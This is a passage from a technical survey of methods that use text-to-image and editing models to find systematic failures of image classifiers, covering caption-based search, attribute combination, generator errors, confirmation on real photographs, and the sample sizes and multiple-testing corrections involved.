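LATTE's lead over SINVAD hardly depends on the assumption. Even if all of SINVAD's images kept their labels, LATTE would match it if only 11% of its own did. The lead over Mimicry depends on it more, because it disappears if LATTE's images keep their labels less than 82% as often as Mimicry's. For instance, if 46% of Mimicry's images keep their labels, at least 38% of LATTE's must too. On ImageNet with VGG19, where the counts are closer, the threshold is 91% instead of 82%.

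LATTE's rate may well be higher than Mimicry's, since LATTE stops at a fixed point instead of looking for the place where two classes are equally likely. Its lower drift also suggests a higher rate. On MNIST, however, the classifier's scores were spread more evenly over the classes for LATTE's images than for those of the other two tools, although LATTE doesn't aim for this. That is less encouraging, because ambiguous digits also tend to produce evenly spread scores.

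LATTE's speed advantage on MNIST is also small compared with the time people need to check the images. It saves about 30 seconds over Mimicry, but one person who spends ten seconds on each of the 2,982 images needs more than eight hours. A random sample of 100 images would take that person about 17 minutes and would be enough to estimate the share of preserved labels to within roughly ten percentage points.

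## Text-to-image models: looking for failures that can be described in words

LATTE can produce thousands of changed predictions in seconds, but it doesn't explain them. Dunn and colleagues had the same difficulty with their failing tests for an unmodified ImageNet classifier. A text-to-image model lets a tester search for a description instead of an image. If a classifier often fails on images of flies on flowers, a developer knows which photographs to collect.

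A single failing image says little about a description, so the tester generates many and measures how often the classifier is wrong. For a class $y$ and a description $z$, the failure rate is

$$r(z) = P\big(f_{pred}(x) \neq y \mid x \text{ generated from } y \text{ and } z\big).$$

A description is interesting if $r(z)$ is clearly higher than the rate for a plain prompt that names only the class. The prompt also supplies the label, so if it asks for a fly, the tester takes "fly" as the correct class without asking anyone to label the image.

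### Captioning the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combine an image generator (Imagen) with a captioning model (Flamingo). For flies, the method works as follows:

1. Generate many images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and keep those that the classifier gets wrong.
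2. Group the failures by predicted class and by similar features.
3. Let the captioning model describe each group. Every caption has to start with the original prompt, so it still names the class.
4. Generate new images from each caption and measure the failure rate.
5. Try each sentence of the caption on its own and drop adjectives, to find a shorter description that fails about as often.

They tested a ResNet-50 and counted an image as a failure only if the model's three highest-scoring classes included neither the correct class nor a closely related one. The three wrong classes in the table were chosen by hand.

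| Class and description found | Wrong class | Any failure, plain → described | This wrong class, plain → described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | snow leopard | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | bee | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | chainlink fence | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

Wiles and colleagues report that the classifier is 3,721 times as likely to mistake a crayfish for a fence when the crayfish is in a net. The ratio is so large mainly because the baseline rate is so small, and measuring that rate took 4.3 million images. The classifier still gets about 94% of the crayfish in nets right. Two vision transformers also confused flies with bees more often when the flies were on flowers, though in only 0.023% and 0.0027% of images.

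A list of 36 further pairs, which uses a looser definition of failure, has much higher rates. For example, the classifier mistook 17.86% of jeeps parked in snow for snowplows. Many of these percentages seem to come from very few images, since 17.86% matches 5 out of 28. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 37%.

### Editing the caption of a real photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from a photograph whose class is known. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture (for example, a painting instead of a photograph). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, changing the rest as little as possible.

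The edited image keeps the original photograph's label, so the edit must not change the class. LANCE discards a caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the class name. A second filter compares the change in the image with the change in the caption and discards the edit if the two don't match.

The experiments used 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. "Rebuilt" images have passed through the diffusion model without an edit, and "random" edits replace an arbitrary word in the caption.

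| Classifier | Original | Rebuilt | Random edits | LANCE | Drop with LANCE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 8.0 |

The rebuilt images are the control that LATTE lacks, and they show that passing through the diffusion model does almost no harm by itself. They don't rule out damage from the edits, which change an image much more than rebuilding does. The random edits help address this, because they moved the images about as far from the originals as LANCE's edits did, by a standard measure of image statistics, but lowered accuracy less.

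Prabhu and colleagues also had 15 people look at 50 edited images. In 95% of the answers, the original label was still plausible. They consider the remaining cases too rare to matter much, but the drops in accuracy are also small. If 5% of the images no longer show their original class and the classifier's answers on all of them are marked wrong, that alone would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 4.0 points (5% of 79.9%), which is most of its drop. Lost labels could account for all of ConvNeXt's drop. Only CLIP's drop is clearly larger than they could explain.

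LANCE's individual findings are more useful than its averages. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers, probably because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. LANCE finds such patterns by grouping similar caption edits within a class and identifying the groups that strongly change the classifier's score. Background changes had the largest effect overall.

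### Combining attributes

LANCE changes one thing at a time, so it misses failures that occur only when several things change together. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) looks for these with a method called PromptAttack. The tester lists attributes and their possible values, and the tool inserts the values into a fixed sentence to make prompts. For minivans there were 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, or 18,720 combinations. A covering array, like those in CIT4DNN, reduced these to 1,230 prompts that still include every combination of values for any three attributes.

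Stable Diffusion made 16 images per prompt. PromptAttack then ranked the prompts by the classifier's median score for a wrong class, because a few badly drawn images hardly affect a median. Each image's label again came from its prompt, which always contained the word "minivan" with extra weight.

VGG16, one of five ImageNet classifiers tested, mistook small orange minivans for snowplows in 25% of generated images that showed them from behind in front of a snowy forest. ViT-B/16 made the same mistake on 300 of 1,000 such images, although it classified the minivans consistently when only one attribute was changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happens because snowplows are often orange and often photographed in snow, and because a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing.

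They also planted faults to see whether PromptAttack finds them. They built a classifier that tells cars from trucks and made it fail on one combination of colour, background and type of car out of 100. Across 20 such faults, 16 images per combination were enough to rank the planted one close to first. This is a cleaner test than Dunn and colleagues' planted faults, because nobody had to judge the images by eye. But all 20 faults were combinations from the tester's list. PromptAttack can't find a failure that depends on an attribute nobody listed, whereas Wiles and colleagues' captions can mention anything the captioning model detects.

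### Starting from a written requirement

More recent work tests whether a network meets a stated requirement. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates images that satisfy the requirement's condition and checks whether the network then behaves as required. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) also varies features that should make no difference. For example, one of its requirements is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, and the colour of that vehicle should be irrelevant.

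SeFaR starts with 100 images on which the network behaves correctly and uses an image-editing model to change one feature in each image ten times, producing 1,000 tests. A vision-language model lists the differences between the failing images and their originals, and a clustering program groups similar answers, such as "blue" and "dark blue". The next round tests the most common groups separately. SeFaR narrowed its search from "the vehicle in front" to the vehicle's colour, and then to blue, green and teal. Teal was not on the tester's list, so SeFaR can find attributes that nobody thought of in advance, which PromptAttack can't do.

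A feature can be common among the failures without causing them. The group for blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but if the editing model paints 69% of all vehicles blue, that figure is no evidence that the colour causes failures. The next round is needed to test whether it does, by making every vehicle blue and measuring the failure rate.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving controller, an object detector and a network that labels terrain on Mars, so their results don't directly apply to image classifiers. For four of the driving requirements, SeFaR's changes to the background caused no failures.

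### When the image does not show what the prompt says

A generated image may not match its prompt. If the tester prompts for a fly and the generator produces a bee, the classifier's label of "bee" is correct, but the tester wrongly records a failure. The risk is greatest for the unusual scenes that testers care about. For example, many photographs show bees on flowers, so a generator trained on them may have learned the same association as the classifier and may produce a bee when the prompt describes a fly on a flower.

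Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 images generated from plain prompts, ten for each of 200 classes. Of these, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family. These rates are low for a 2022 generator but higher than most of the failure rates in the paper's main experiment. For example, the classifier labeled 0.72% of the images of flies on flowers as bees, and in principle all of those images could actually show bees. The check covered only plain prompts, and longer prompts can produce wrong images more often. One prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

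If $g$ is the share of images that do not show the class and $e$ is the classifier's error rate on the others, the observed failure rate is about

$$r = g + (1-g)\,e.$$

Suppose the classifier fails on 10 of 100 generated images, and a person finds that 4 of those 10 don't show the requested class. The true error rate is then 6 out of 96, or 6.25%, assuming the classifier never gives the requested class to an image that doesn't show it. The person checks only 10 images instead of all 100.

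A generated image can also match its label but not the rest of its prompt. One of PromptAttack's prompts placed minivans in front of "sunny people", and many of the images had no people. Another asked for lightning and mostly produced well-lit scenes. The classifier's mistakes on these images may be real, but a developer who responded by photographing minivans in thunderstorms would be solving the wrong problem. In a test with cars, the generated image matched the requested colour, background and type 89% of the time, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Even if all the attributes are present, the images may be too alike. Metzen and colleagues noticed this for one group of people and concluded that the error probably affected a narrower group than the prompt described.

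These generators are known to handle prompts about rare or complicated scenes poorly. *FineGRAIN* (2025) catalogues their typical failures, which include errors in actions, human anatomy and readable text. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 used older generators, and newer ones probably follow prompts better. The error rates reported then may be higher or lower today.

Several controls help to separate the generator's errors from the classifier's without human labels:

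- Try another classifier on the same images. ConvNeXt-B took only 1% of the orange minivans for snowplows, compared with VGG16's 25%. If the images had really shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B would probably have said so too.
- Keep the generator and remove the suspected cause. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) does this for a bias linked to objects' typical colours. When the same generator drew the objects in unnatural colours, the bias disappeared, so a hidden trace left by the generator was not the cause.
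- Use another generator. With DALL·E 2, the ResNet-50 called none of 30 plain flies bees, but it did so for nine of 30 flies on flowers.

The last control is weaker than it looks, because two generators trained on similar pictures from the web may make the same mistake. The control also shows how much a failure rate depends on the generator. The classifier failed on 12 of DALL·E 2's 30 images of plain flies, but on fewer than one in 200 of Imagen's.

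The first control is also useful for the larger collections of failures from Wiles and colleagues, who gathered 12,332 generated images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. This could mean that the networks share a weakness or that the images don't show the intended class. But models trained on more data failed on only 39% to 53% and classified the rest correctly, so at least about half of the images very probably do show the intended class.

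### Do the failures recur on real photographs?

The most convincing check uses real photographs rather than generated images. Wiles and colleagues downloaded 30 pictures for each of four searches. When the search for flies specified a flower, the number classified as bees rose from zero to two, which could easily be chance. When the search for crayfish specified a net, the number classified as fences rose from zero to four, which is more suggestive but still not conclusive.

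They then downloaded up to 100 pictures for each prompt from the longer list and tested five ResNet-50 networks on them. For most of the pairs, the expected mistake never occurred, with or without the description. It occurred for six pairs, and for all six it was more common with the description. The table compares the rates for four of these pairs with those on generated images.

| Class and description | Wrong class | Generated images, plain → described | Real photographs, plain → described |
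|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | hummingbird | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | agama | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, on a small island | submarine | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter, with a flame | candle | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

Real photographs show the effect in the same direction but at a different size. Generated images overstate the problem with lighters by a factor of 16 and understate the one with chameleons by a factor of four. Most of the pairs on the list never occurred in real photographs, so they remain unconfirmed. This isn't evidence against the method, because 100 photographs are too few to reveal a mistake that happens once in a thousand.

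Generators also produce a different mix of images from the one the classifier will handle in use. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, whereas Wiles and colleagues estimate that one in 10,000 real crayfish is. Generated images can also have the opposite problem of being too typical. The ResNet-50 failed on 8% of flies in real ImageNet test images, twice its rate on generated flies on flowers, though it is unclear from the paper whether both rates use the same strict definition of failure.

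Metzen and colleagues found 16 real photographs that matched the description of the orange minivan. VGG16 classified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six that way. This supports the finding for VGG16, but ConvNeXt-B had made that mistake on only 1% of the generated images, so a tester who relied on those images would have missed a fault that the model seems to have. The study had no comparison group of ordinary minivan photographs, so we can't tell from these 16 how much of the error is due to the features described.

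*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical image generator that takes no text prompt. The generator changes a recorded attribute of a chest X-ray or mammogram, such as the type of scanner or the patient's sex, and largely preserves the anatomy. The researchers compared classifiers' results on these images with their results on real data that differed in the same way. The generated images predicted the direction and relative size of the changes in performance much better than simple changes of brightness or contrast did. This is better evidence that results on generated images carry over to real ones than a handful of downloaded photographs. However, the generator was built for one kind of image, so the finding may not hold for a general text-to-image model.

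### How many images one description needs

A failure rate measured on a few images is very uncertain. If the true rate is near $p$ and the tester wants to be within $d$ of it with 95% confidence, the number of images needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points,

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384.$$

Generating the images takes about 12 minutes at the 1.9 seconds per image that Maryam and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion on ImageNet. About 38 of the images will be failures, and a person can check whether these show the right class in a little over six minutes, at ten seconds each. Testing one description therefore takes only about 18 minutes.

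Rare failures take far more images to measure. A tester needs about 4,200 images to measure a rate near 1% to within 0.3 points, which is the same precision relative to the rate. The total also grows with the number of descriptions. Testing each of PromptAttack's 1,230 minivan prompts with 384 images would take 472,320 images and more than ten days of computing on the same equipment. With 16 images per prompt, as in the experiment, it takes 19,680 images and about ten and a half hours.

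### False findings among many descriptions

This saving makes the results less reliable, because the worst result among many small samples is often due to chance. Suppose that all 1,230 descriptions have the same true failure rate of 10%, so no description makes failure more likely. The chance that at least six of 16 images fail is only 0.33% for each description, but this should happen for about four of the 1,230. A tester who looked only at the top of the list would see about four descriptions with failure rates of 37.5% or more, and could probably think of a plausible but wrong explanation for each.

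A significance test at the usual 5% level could still flag about 60 of the 1,230 descriptions even if none were worse than average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,230, or about 0.00004. With 16 images per description, only descriptions with very high failure rates would then be flagged.

It is usually better to search with small samples and then retest the most promising descriptions on new images. Retesting the top 20 with 384 images each adds 7,680 images, so the whole procedure takes between 14 and 15 hours instead of ten days. If a description's failure rate was high only by chance in the first round, it will fall back to about 10%. The corrected threshold is also less strict, at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, because the second round includes only 20 tests.

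The published studies do part of this. Metzen and colleagues generated 400 images for each of the minivan subgroups they illustrate, so VGG16's 25% is accurate to about four percentage points. Wiles and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times for flies on flowers and crayfish in nets, and both differences were far too large to be due to chance. But they picked those two for their high failure rates, and the repetition is not evidence about the 36 pairs on the longer list.

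New images from the same generator also repeat its mistakes. If it tends to draw bees on flowers when the prompt asks for flies, the second round will appear to confirm the false finding. So someone has to look at the failures from the second round, about 770 images if the rates are near 10%, which takes roughly two hours.
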